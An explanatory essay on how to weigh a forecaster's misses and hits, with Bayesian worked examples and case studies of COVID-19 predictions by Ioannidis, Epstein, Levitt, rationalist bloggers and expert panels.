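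There is better evidence from 2021. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) combined 2,021 forecasts collected from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open between January and June, and compared the results with an average of up to 48 computer models. For weekly deaths, the crowd was off by 7% on average and the models by 10%. For weekly cases, both were off by about 33%. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding crowd forecasts to model forecasts improved predictions of cases but made little difference for deaths.

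These forecasts looked only a few weeks ahead, and the forecasters had a year of data. The results show that practised amateurs can match specialists' models under those conditions, but they aren't a fair standard for someone estimating the final toll in March 2020. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) calls the company's superforecasters exceptionally accurate on nine questions about when entertainment, sport, travel and education would reopen, though the company was reviewing a service it sells.

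Specialists do not always forecast better than the public. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) describes two studies of how well social scientists predicted the pandemic's effects on society. In one, the researchers asked for quick guesses about the following two years. In the other, more than 100 teams used past data to forecast monthly changes in areas such as prejudice, well-being, violence and political polarisation from May 2020 to May 2021.

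In both studies, the social scientists were generally no more accurate than the public, and they often did worse than simple statistical models. They were less confident than the public, which counts in their favour. Teams did better if they knew the particular subject, drew members from several fields, or used simple models and past data. Being wrong about polarisation in 2020 was therefore a common mistake, and it is weaker evidence about an individual social scientist than about how far anyone should rely on social scientists for such forecasts.

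### Who saw the pandemic early

A forecaster who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong deserves extra credit, for the same reason that a lone miss deserves extra blame. Online rationalists are a loose community interested in probability and errors of reasoning, and many of them write on the forum LessWrong. Some of them have claimed this credit for COVID-19.

Falkovich published the best-known statement of the claim, *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), on his blog on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. The title refers to a 1960s experiment in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke as long as others in it seemed calm. Falkovich argued that most people were waiting for social permission to prepare for the virus, and that rationalists had noticed the danger weeks earlier because they cared less about looking odd.

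His claim can be checked against the dates.

| Date (2020) | Online rationalists | Press, officials and markets |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 January | Matthew Barnett puts the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2%; a LessWrong thread discusses emergency supplies | In a US poll, 37% are very concerned about the virus spreading there |
| 2 February | | The New York Times reports that many leading experts think a pandemic is likely |
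| 5–14 February | Three LessWrong posts, on hand hygiene, lasting disability and Metaculus forecasts | US share prices reach record highs |
| About 17 February | Falkovich sells a tenth of his shares | Share prices remain near their peak |
| 24–26 February | Posts appear almost daily | Share prices fall sharply; the CDC, the US public health agency, warns of severe disruption to daily life; San Francisco declares an emergency |
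| 27–28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* appears and the number of posts starts to surge | |

A LessWrong member did a similar check in *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* and concluded that the forum had lagged the stock market by about a week. Other members disputed this. One said the market's fall began on 24 February, not on the 20th as the post had it, which would shorten the lag to a few days. Others had been preparing without posting about it, or thought the number of posts was a poor measure of how good the early information was. A hospital worker in Australia wrote that the forum had been two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers.

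The evidence against the rationalists is selective too. The New York Times ran about 85 articles on the virus in the first week of February, and very few tried to judge whether it would spread worldwide, so a reader would have needed to pick out the right one. The people in the January poll were also quite worried about Ebola and Zika, so some of their worry had little to do with the new virus.

Disease specialists have a stronger claim to have been early. *Experts shmexperts*, a blog post from April 2020, compares dated statements by Imperial College with those of two commentators, the economist Robin Hanson and the columnist Ross Douthat. On 25 January Imperial estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others. On 29 January Douthat wrote that America's problems in the 2020s were ones of "decadence" rather than crisis. Hanson recognised in the first half of February that the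 virus would spread widely.

On these dates, some rationalists were ahead of much of the press and many officials, but behind the epidemiologists. The forum as a whole became alarmed at about the same time as the CDC, which is respectable for amateurs but weak evidence of a special talent for forecasting. *Seeing the Smoke* gives no probability that anyone could score. Falkovich's sale of shares, though only one decision by one person, is better evidence than his essay because he sold before prices fell and would have lost money if they had kept rising.

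Defenders of the rationalists also point to Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, who later credited the community with convincing him that Britain had to change its coronavirus policy. If his account is right, their writing was useful, and the need for a change can't have been obvious to everyone in government. But his account mainly shows whom he was reading, and a warning can influence a powerful reader without being the first or the best available. More than 200 scientists publicly called for tougher measures on 14 March, and Imperial College published its projections two days later, a week before the government announced a lockdown.

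People with good judgement are also much easier to recognise once the outcome is known. In March 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On “armchair epidemiology”* that the crisis had increased his faith in his ability to recognise such people, whether or not they were epidemiologists, and that he regretted not listening to them more in January and February. Someone who worries about every new disease will be early for the one that becomes a pandemic, so a fair test has to include the occasions when the same people worried and little happened. It should also include how they responded to good news. According to *How we failed*, a critical post from within the closely related effective altruism community, its members were slow to relax their precautions as estimates of the risk improved, even for outdoor activities after vaccination.

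### Acting on a modest probability

Alexander thinks people arguing over who predicted the pandemic overlook the main failure, which was how journalists handled uncertainty. They had no proof that the virus would cause a disaster, he says, so they wrote as if it would not. He doesn't blame them for failing to predict the pandemic, because doing so in mid-February was very hard. The superforecasters and the stock market both got it wrong, and he had not predicted it either.

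Alexander thinks journalists should have asked the experts how sure they were. If the experts gave a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people, that should have been the headline. A government that heard 10% or 20% should have weighed the downsides of quarantines and social distancing against the harm they might prevent, and he thinks these measures would have been worthwhile.

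Alexander's best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that the possibility remained, and she later urged readers to stock up on essentials. Her prediction was wrong if scored as a yes or no, but her advice was right and did not depend on the prediction. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave similar warnings about COVID-19 in February and about Ebola in 2014, when she cited an official projection of a million cases. The actual number was about 30,000, but Alexander does not count this against her because she had said only that the danger was serious enough to prepare for.

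The argument works best for cheap precautions. Falkovich put the cost of a month's food and disinfectant at $100. At a 3% chance of needing them, the supplies are worth buying if they would save the household from a loss of more than about $3,300. At a 20% chance, that threshold falls to $500. Many people would buy them in either case. Closing schools and businesses costs far more, so the decision to close them could depend on whether the chance is 3% or 20%. Alexander goes too far when he says that for people who handle uncertainty well, exact predictions become "almost superfluous".

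Alexander's account of the experts is also questionable. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance to a particular number of cases by a particular date, and they could have thought a pandemic much more likely. The New York Times had already reported on 2 February that many leading specialists expected one. Journalists who wrote reassuring articles later that month had less excuse than Alexander allows, since they could have found alarmed experts to quote.

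Tufekci's case raises a different problem. If people get credit for warning of a disaster that happens but no blame for warning of one that doesn't, no outcome can count against them. Stating probabilities solves this, because readers can then check each person's calibration over many warnings.

The same reasoning applies to people who offered reassurance. Epstein's "more probable than not" allowed up to a 49% chance that more than 50,000 people would die worldwide. He used the forecast to argue that officials were overreacting, but whether they were depended on the chance of a toll in the millions, and he gave no figure for that.

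## Calculate how much one miss should count

Suppose a commentator with no known record says she is 95% sure of something, and it does not happen. A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount her next claim, but first has to specify what kinds of forecaster she might be and how often each kind misses.

### A miss by a stranger

In the simplest version there are two kinds. Calibrated forecasters miss 5% of the claims they make at 95%, as they should, and overconfident ones miss 30%. The reader starts with a 30% chance that the commentator is overconfident, which is odds of 3 to 7. Because an overconfident forecaster is six times as likely to miss, the likelihood ratio is 6:

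3/7 × 6 = 18/7

Odds of 18 to 7 are a probability of 72%, so she is now more likely overconfident than not. The reader can use this to work out how often her next 95% claim should come true:

Before the miss: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

After the miss: 0.28 × 95% + 0.72 × 70% = 77%

Correcting stated probabilities like this for a known tendency toward over- or underconfidence is called recalibration. The reader was already discounting her claims before she missed, because some strangers are overconfident. The miss lowers the reader's confidence in her next claim by another 10.5 percentage points, but that claim is still more than three times as likely to be true as false.

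A hit would have changed the reader's estimate much less. Both kinds of forecaster are usually right, so a hit lowers the chance that she is overconfident only from 30% to 24%, and raises the probability that her next claim is right from 87.5% to 89%. It takes about six hits to cancel one miss.

### The same miss after forty claims

Another forecaster has made 40 unrelated claims at 95% and got 38 of them right. Each hit favours calibration by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and each miss divides the total by six:

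(0.95/0.70)³⁸ × (0.05/0.30)² ≈ 110,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 3,000

The forecaster's record favours calibration by about 3,000 to 1, and a miss on the next claim would reduce that to about 500 to 1. Multiplying by the reader's initial odds of 7 to 3 in favour of calibration gives about 1,200 to 1, so even after the miss, the reader can treat the forecaster's next 95% claim as 95% likely for practical purposes.

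The likelihood ratio was 6 in both cases, but the stranger lost 10.5 points and the established forecaster lost about 0.02. A miss therefore matters most when the reader knows little else about the forecaster. Most readers of Richard Epstein's article were in that position in March 2020, because he had spent his career in law and had no earlier epidemic forecasts for them to check.

A record can protect a forecaster like this only if some people are consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on 530 experts in 49 panels, who had answered questions from their own fields. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts had been luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but the odds against that ranged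 from a million to one to a trillion to one. About 70% of Philip Tetlock's first-year superforecasters also kept the title in the second year, according to *Book Review* (2016), a review of his book on them.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The 30% figures are guesses, and a reader could reasonably choose others. In the table, calibrated forecasters still miss 5% of the time.

| Initial chance of overconfidence | Miss rate if overconfident | Likelihood ratio | Chance of overconfidence after one miss | Next "95%" before the miss | Next "95%" after the miss |
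|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 6 | 40% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 30% | 30% | 6 | 72% | 87.5% | 77% |
| 50% | 30% | 6 | 86% | 82.5% | 74% |
| 30% | 10% | 2 | 46% | 93.5% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 10 | 81% | 81.5% | 59% |

The miss rate matters more than the initial chance, and some evidence suggests what it should be. Tetlock's volunteers missed 10% of the time when they were 95% confident, so for them a single miss hardly changes anything. The economic forecasters in The Irish Times missed a third of the time when they were 100% confident. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* notes that ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time have contained it as little as half the time. A miss rate of 30% therefore seems fair for a commentator whose predictions nobody scores, but too harsh for a practised forecaster.

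The initial probability you assign to overconfidence should depend on how far ahead the prediction is. The New York Fed compared professional forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors. The two roughly matched for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones.

The long record is weaker evidence of calibration than the figure of 3,000 to 1 implies. If overconfident forecasters miss only 10% of the time, 38 hits in 40 favour calibration by about 2 to 1, and one more miss reduces that to about 1 to 1. Forty claims are enough to rule out gross overconfidence, but they barely distinguish a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%.

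Real forecasters also have more than two possible miss rates. A reader can allow for any miss rate by treating the initial opinion as a small imaginary record, say one miss in eight claims, which gives the same 87.5% as before. After the stranger's miss, the record is two misses in nine, so her next 95% claim should be read as 78%, almost exactly the two-type result. For the established forecaster, adding the imaginary claims to the real ones gives three misses in 48 before the new miss and four in 49 after it, so the reading falls from 94% to 92%. That change is still small, but it is about a hundred times the change in the two-type version, which did not allow for a slightly overconfident forecaster.

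### When the forecast is a number

Counting hits and misses treats a narrow miss and an enormous one alike, which loses a lot of information when the forecast is a number, such as Epstein's forecast of 500 American deaths. He gave no range, but suppose he was 95% sure the toll would be within a factor of ten of his forecast, between 50 and 5,000.

The natural scale for such a claim is logarithmic. Each factor of ten is one step, and a forecast ten times too low is as far off as one ten times too high. If errors on this scale follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. One step is therefore 1.96 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 0.51 steps. An outcome near 350,000, roughly the US toll at the end of 2020, is 700 times the forecast:

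log₁₀(700) = 2.85 steps

2.85 ÷ 0.51 = 5.6 standard deviations

Measured against the eventual 1.1 million deaths, the miss would be 6.6 standard deviations. Under the normal curve, the chance of an outcome at least 5.6 standard deviations above the forecast is about one in 80 million. That is too unlikely to put down to bad luck, so the error model is wrong. It assumed that Epstein's errors follow a normal curve centred on his forecast, with a 95% range of a factor of ten.

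The outcome is about 330,000 times more probable if the forecaster is really only accurate to within a factor of 1,000 than if the narrower range is right, which would outweigh almost any initial trust in the narrower range. If the toll had been 5,500, just outside the narrower range, it would have been only about twice as probable under the wider one. Simply counting hits and misses gives 6 in both cases.

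The one in 80 million figure is not a sound measure of Epstein's reliability, though, because human errors don't follow a normal curve. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets and found fat tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than the normal curve allows. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found the same in 10,189 expert forecasts. As he added more forecasts, the average error never settled, because larger errors kept turning up. His measure probably exaggerates the problem, because he used percentage errors, and a forecast of a death toll can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. Epstein's forecast was too low, so its error would be only 99.9%.

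The chance of a miss this large depends greatly on the shape of the tail. Under a standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, with the same 95% range of a factor of ten, the chance of an outcome this far above the forecast is about one in 300. The range still looks very doubtful, but a good enough record could now outweigh the evidence against it.

### Misses that a critic picked

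These calculations assume that the reader chose the claim before knowing how it turned out. Critics usually choose it afterwards. Suppose a critic searches 40 claims that a forecaster made at 95% confidence, finds a miss, and publishes it. A calibrated forecaster has an 87% chance of at least one miss in 40, and an overconfident one is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.87, or about 1.15, and the probability of overconfidence rises from 30% to 33%, rather than to the 72% it would reach if the claim had been chosen in advance. Even two misses found this way have a ratio of only 1.7, compared with 36 for two misses in two claims. Readers can't judge how much a published miss should count unless the critic reports how many claims they searched.

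Searching many people for one who missed is different from searching one person's claims for a miss. Suppose 1,000 professors each make a single forecast at 95%, and a critic picks out one who missed. The miss still counts six to one against that professor, because overconfident professors are six times as likely to miss. It is no evidence against professors in general, since about 50 would have missed even if all 1,000 had been calibrated. Epstein's error can therefore count in full against his own epidemic forecasts, but a list of eminent people who were wrong about COVID-19 can't show that eminent people forecast badly.

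Michael Levitt's record looks poor if you quote only his forecasts for Israel and the United States, and good if you quote only his predicted totals for China.

People also select by outcome when they judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. Each simulated outcome was the sum of a part that could be known in advance and a part that could not. The perfect forecaster announced the knowable part. The "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, a huge exaggeration when 95% of outcomes fall between about −2 and 2. A third forecaster always announced the long-run average of zero. The table gives their average errors over 10,000 cases.

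| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all cases, the extremist's errors were about four times as large as the perfect forecaster's, but in the highest 5%, the extremist did best. Extreme outcomes mostly occur when the unknowable part is large, so even a perfect forecast is usually too low then, and a forecaster who always exaggerates gets closer.

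A pandemic that kills millions is an extreme outcome, and anyone who ranks forecasters by early 2020 alone is looking only at a case where the extreme outcome happened. Lerch and colleagues also cite the Italian seismologists tried for not warning the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of them in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. To address the statistical problem, Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For someone who claims 95% confidence, that means collecting every 95% claim before looking at any of the results.

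The bias also affects what forecasters say. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate how likely those events are.

### Misses with a common cause

Three independent misses at 95% have a combined likelihood ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. If the three misses share a cause, the ratio is much closer to 6.

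Treating misses as independent is a reasonable approximation when the questions cover scattered topics. Cooke looked at where the true value fell within each expert's range of possibilities. Experts answering the same question tended to err in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.39, but the correlation between different questions was only 0.06. The approximation fails in a pandemic, which affects the answers to many questions at once.

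Scott Alexander has published and graded his own predictions since 2014, and *2020 Predictions* is an unusually full example. Of the claims he made at 80% confidence, 14 were right and 8 wrong, or 64% right. At 90%, 16 were right and 3 wrong, or 84% right. Both rates are below his stated confidence, but a calibrated forecaster making independent claims would do at least as badly about one time in 18 at 80% and nearly three times in ten at 90%.

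Suppose an overconfident forecaster misses twice as often as claimed, which means 40% of the time when 80% confident and 20% of the time when 90% confident. If Alexander's 41 claims were independent, they would favour overconfidence by about 5.5 to 1, slightly less than the stranger's single miss at 95% confidence does.

Alexander's mistakes that year were not independent. He traced most of them to two errors. He had expected lockdowns to end much sooner, and he had not foreseen a dispute with The New York Times that led him to take down his blog. The same expectation about lockdowns led him to give a 90% chance that he would stop working from home, a 95% chance that his regular Dungeons & Dragons game would restart, and a 60% chance that he would travel to Alaska.

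He did not count how many misses came from each error, but the count could change the conclusion. If six of the eight misses at 80% came from the two shocks, counting each shock as one miss leaves four misses and 14 hits. The evidence at that level then favors calibration by about 3.5 to 1, instead of overconfidence by about 4.6 to 1. This recount is too generous because some of the hits must also have shared a cause, so a fair recount would group hits and misses by the same rule.

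Alexander first refused to treat the shocks as an excuse, since a calibrated forecaster is supposed to allow for surprises, but then wondered whether they were a fair excuse after all. If most years are normal and a few are strange, and nobody knows in advance which is which, a forecaster who is calibrated over the long run should look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. He was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020, so the errors would cancel out if two years in every seven were like 2020 and the rest like 2019.

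The argument's arithmetic is sound, so one year's results are a poor test even when they include dozens of claims. But it is a weaker defence of these particular predictions, because Alexander made them in the spring, when the pandemic was already under way, and the only surprise was how long the lockdowns lasted. He seems to have forecast the epidemic well but failed to work out what it meant for his own plans. He put 80% on a US death toll between 100,000 and 3 million by the end of the year and 50% on fewer than 300,000, and the toll was about 337,000.

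### Credit for hits

Everything that weakens the evidence from a miss also weakens the evidence from a hit. Admirers select a forecaster's hits just as critics select the misses, several hits can come from one lucky assumption, and in a large enough group of forecasters someone will be right by chance.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The most accurate forecasters gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones were scattered around the true probabilities, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, skill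 mattered more. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, although people who read the same news tend to be wrong together. Superforecasters continued to do well from year to year, which suggests that real tournaments reward skill better than his simulation did, but winning one is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

A correct call of something extreme can even count against a forecaster. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of economists. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that, in the model, people who weigh all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to whatever signal they have predict them often.

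Suppose an extreme event happens on 5 occasions out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts it twice and is right once, while an overreacting forecaster predicts it 33 times and is right three times. The overreacting forecaster makes three times as many correct predictions of the event, so for someone who hears only about those, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of poor judgement. Yet counting both false alarms and missed events, the careful forecaster is wrong on 5 of the 100 occasions and the overreacting forecaster on 32.

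The laboratory results fitted the model. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people whose wild bets succeeded were remembered for them but were, on average, the worst predictors.

Denrell and Fang used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from The Wall Street Journal's survey. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing firm that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

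These data are thin support for such a broad conclusion. Three years is a short time to judge people who predict rare events, and a financial crisis during them might have changed the ranking. Part of the result also follows almost automatically from how Denrell and Fang defined an extreme forecast, which was one more than 20% above or below the average forecast. Anyone who often makes such forecasts will have large errors whenever the outcome is ordinary. The useful finding is that even the analyst with the most successes had not predicted enough extreme outcomes correctly to offset those errors.

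Extreme forecasts may also reflect ambition more than poor judgement. Denrell chose the Journal's survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but they could still gain attention by standing out. An online post written with the forecaster alexrjl describes the same problem in tournaments that give prizes only to the top few, where predicting a surprise can be the best way to win, even for someone who doesn't expect it to happen. The reader should discount the forecast in either case, but a forecaster who exaggerated for a prize may have good private judgement.

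The paper concludes that a correct extreme prediction may indicate poor ability. Denrell went further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all." That is too strong as a general rule. He accepted that winning a sprint shows skill, because luck plays little part in it, and he thought well of Nate Silver, the election forecaster who called all 50 states correctly in 2012 while saying much the same as other analysts. The paper's result also concerns single best guesses, so it gives no reason to distrust someone who put a 10% chance on a pandemic in January 2020.

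## Find the cause of the error

Two forecasters can miss by the same factor for different reasons, and so need different corrections. Someone who used a poor estimate of the death rate needs a better estimate, but someone with a mistaken theory of how epidemics end will go wrong again however good the estimates are. Forecasters can often find the cause by going back to what they wrote when they made the forecast, correcting one assumption at a time, and seeing how much of the error disappears.

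### A wrong input

The error in John Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 US deaths is easy to trace, whether or not he meant it as a forecast, because he multiplied three numbers: a population of 330 million, an infection rate of 1%, and a death rate of 0.3% among those infected. The eventual toll of 1.1 million was about 110 times as high. He had the population right, so the error came from the other two numbers.

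Once we pick a death rate per infection, we can work out how many Americans must have caught the virus for 1.1 million to die. Recchia and colleagues scored their survey against 2020 estimates of 0.46% worldwide and 1.18% in Britain. Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to John Ioannidis* finds a lower limit for the American rate by assuming that everyone in the country had caught the virus. With 1.1 million deaths, that limit is 0.33%.

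| Death rate among the infected | Share infected | Error from the death rate | Error from the share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (lower limit) | 100% | 1.1 times | 100 times |
| 0.46% (worldwide estimate) | 72% | 1.5 times | 72 times |
| 1.18% (British estimate) | 28% | 3.9 times | 28 times |

These sums are rough because some people caught the virus more than once and vaccines later made it less deadly. But the share infected accounts for most of the error in every row.

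By 6 April, the United States had reported 336,776 cases and 9,655 deaths. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) later wrote in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that infections in many parts of the country were more than ten times the reported number. If infections nationwide were ten times the reported number, about 3.4 million Americans, or 1% of the population, had caught the virus by 6 April, and 0.29% of those infected had died. Both percentages almost match Ioannidis's assumptions of three weeks earlier. The true death rate was higher because some of those infected had yet to die, but these figures also show that his main mistake was to assume the epidemic would stop at 1%.

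A forecaster can fix this by giving every input a range and checking which one changes the result most. Ioannidis gave a range for the death rate, 0.05% to 1%, but used a single value for the share infected. With 1% infected, his range produces between 1,650 and 33,000 deaths. If we instead hold the death rate at 0.3% and vary the share infected from 1% to the 60% in his pessimistic scenario, the result is between 9,900 and 594,000 deaths.

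Ioannidis wrote about the error in his later forecast of fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. On 11 June, he and his colleagues posted the first version of a paper that criticised other people's forecasts but did not mention his. Six days later Andrew Gelman counted the 40,000 forecast as an error, and the 25 June version of the paper included a box that Ioannidis called "a fool's confession". In it he wrote that he had "behaved like an expert" by endorsing a number for a journalist. He also blamed weekend delays in reporting deaths, a broad definition of a COVID-19 death, and above all the devastation of nursing homes, which he had not imagined would still be unprotected.

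Nursing-home deaths don't fully explain the error. Ioannidis and colleagues put the share of US COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes and similar places at 42% to 52%, and the total by 23 June at 116,400. That leaves 56,000 to 68,000 deaths elsewhere, so the forecast would have been too low even if no nursing-home resident had died. Ioannidis also says he had been trying since mid-March to publish a warning about nursing homes. If so, he knew about the danger and left it out of his estimate, which is a fault in his method as well as in his data.

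### A wrong theory

Richard Epstein got his low numbers from a theory about evolution. In his March essay for the Hoover Institution, he argued that some strains of a virus are deadlier than others, and that a deadly strain can spread before it kills its host while people take no precautions. Once people keep their distance, he argued, the deadliest strains kill their hosts too soon to spread, and milder ones replace them. He therefore expected both the number of infections and their severity to fall, with warmer weather helping. His example was AIDS, which he believed had given way to a milder form in the 1990s. He thought the coronavirus would weaken faster than AIDS had because it spreads through droplets and contact.

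The theory works only if a virus loses many chances to spread by killing its host, and with COVID-19 it loses very few. *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* explains that people become infectious before they have symptoms, and that those who die usually do so several weeks after infection. By then, according to *Evolutionary implications of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination for the future design of vaccination strategies*, they have infected most of the people they were going to infect. The standard version of the theory also requires a higher viral load to mean a higher risk of death, but *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent* says that it did not.

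Epstein's timing was just as weak. When asked how long the virus would take to weaken, he said, "It could be a week. It could be a month. It could be longer," in an interview quoted in The Nation's *All the President's Crackpots*. A toll of 500 or 5,000 deaths required it to weaken within weeks. By his own account, AIDS took about a decade to decline, and he accepted that better medicines were part of the reason. The coronavirus at first grew more dangerous. *Increased preference for lysine over arginine in spike proteins of SARS-CoV-2 BA.2.86* dates the turn to Omicron, a late-2021 variant that spread more easily and was less severe. Most of the 1.1 million American deaths had occurred by then.

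There is a better argument for milder strains. *Evaluating alternative hypotheses to explain the downward trend in the indices* suggests that people with severe symptoms are more likely to get tested and isolated, which would give mild strains an advantage even if no one died. That might matter over years, but it doesn't justify a forecast about the spring of 2020. Epstein had better reason to expect that people would protect themselves, which many early models left out.

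He misdiagnosed his own error. In his April revision for the Hoover Institution, he called his numbers the largest unforced intellectual error of his career but "in no way essential" to his argument. He still thought the standard models' totals were too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, and pointed out that deaths were far below them. But he had described the model he was criticising as starting with a slow takeoff, so a low count in early April was not evidence against it. Reducing a projection of a million deaths by a factor of ten would have given about 100,000, which was also wrong.

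He could have found the real fault within weeks. In March he had seen no sign that daily cases would reach the thousands, but they averaged about 22,000 between 24 March and 6 April. At the end of March he told an interviewer that he would be "much more compromised" if deaths kept exploding (Boing Boing, 2020). US deaths rose from under 10,000 on 6 April to 50,000 on 23 April. Saying in advance what result would count against a doubtful theory is the right way to handle it, provided the forecaster gives up the theory when that result occurs.

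### A curve stretched too far

Michael Levitt noticed in the data that epidemics slow down steadily, and he used a formula called the Gompertz curve to predict where they would stop. *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line* describes the method. The curve rises quickly, bends, and levels off at a final total. With the right final total, a particular double logarithm of the data falls on a straight line, so the forecaster tries different totals and keeps the one that gives the straightest line.

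The formula can be rearranged to show when this is safe:

final total = total so far × e^(g × U)

Here g is the current daily growth rate, and U is the number of days in which that rate falls by about 63%. Suppose deaths are growing by 20% a day. The final total will be 55 times the current one if U is 20 days, and 148 times if U is 25 days. When growth has slowed to 2% a day, the same two values of U give final totals of 1.5 and 1.65 times the current one. A five-day error in U can therefore nearly triple the forecast early in an epidemic but changes it by about a tenth near the end.

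Levitt accurately forecast China's totals near the end of its first wave, when growth had almost stopped. China also kept strict controls in place until the wave was over, so growth did not restart. When he forecast at most ten deaths in Israel, nobody there had died yet, so he had no curve to fit and assumed that growth would slow as it had in other places.

On a Gompertz curve, daily deaths rise once and fall once. Deaths in the United States had already stopped following that pattern when Levitt announced on 25 July that the epidemic would be over in four weeks. Average daily deaths had fallen to 516 in the week ending 4 July, but were back to about 1,000 by 23 July. A forecaster can start a new curve for a new wave, but then faces the problem of forecasting from an early stage again.

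According to Times Higher Education, Levitt argued that the virus slowed too early for everyone to have been susceptible. He thought many people might already have some immunity, and that an epidemic would end once 15% of the population had caught the virus. Changes in behaviour could have produced the same slowing, but their effect would end when people relaxed, while immunity would last longer. Even at the high British death rate, 1.1 million American deaths imply that 28% of Americans caught the virus, nearly twice Levitt's threshold. New variants and fading immunity may account for some of that gap.

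Reporting delays make this kind of extrapolation worse. Suppose 100, 110, 121 and 133 people die on four successive days, but officials have recorded all of the first day's deaths, 90% of the second's, 75% of the third's and half of the fourth's. The record shows 100, 99, 91 and 67 deaths, so a growing epidemic seems to be shrinking. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that the main sources disagreed about how many people had died each day in New York, and that one source showed a negative number for 19 April after correcting earlier errors. Delays may have encouraged Levitt in July, since he was relying on deaths from all causes, which take weeks to count fully. But they can't explain why he dismissed the rise in reported COVID-19 deaths.

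The curve is useful over short periods. *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading* fitted it to data from Chinese regions at several stages of the epidemic, and the early fits gave different final totals from the late ones. Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues (2024), in *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases*, got accurate forecasts two weeks ahead after correcting for each country's reporting patterns. Levitt could have checked his curve the same way, by fitting it to the data available on earlier dates and seeing how far ahead it stayed accurate.

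He has said he regrets the July forecast, but he told Times Higher Education that the official death toll is misleading because many of the dead "would have died anyway". The test he set in July avoided that problem by counting deaths from all causes, and his forecast failed it.

### One model used alone

An amateur forecaster who reviewed two of their own pandemic predictions found the same fault in both. In January 2020, they thought the worry online was probably overblown because several recent disease scares had fizzled out. In March 2021, they forecast a range of dates for when the typical US state would open vaccination to everyone. They counted that forecast as half a success because it came true only narrowly, and only because they had added a few days to each end of the range without a good reason.

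Each time, they had used a single method. For January, they could also have looked at infection rates and asked how likely containment was to fail, which they thought would have led them to estimate about a 30% chance of a pandemic. But the 30% is a guess made with hindsight. A reader objected that it would have been too high at the start of January, given what was public, and too low by the end.

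The forecaster now uses at least two models for every prediction. Averaging their answers should reduce the error, and the gap between the answers shows how uncertain the prediction is. Before a gathering in New York, the forecaster calculated the risk of infection and then compared the result with what had happened at similar events. The method fails if the extra model is bad enough, and the forecaster's example of such a model was asking one passer-by whether he had COVID-19. A forecaster can easily test the change by recording each model's answer alongside the average and checking which scores best over the next few dozen questions.

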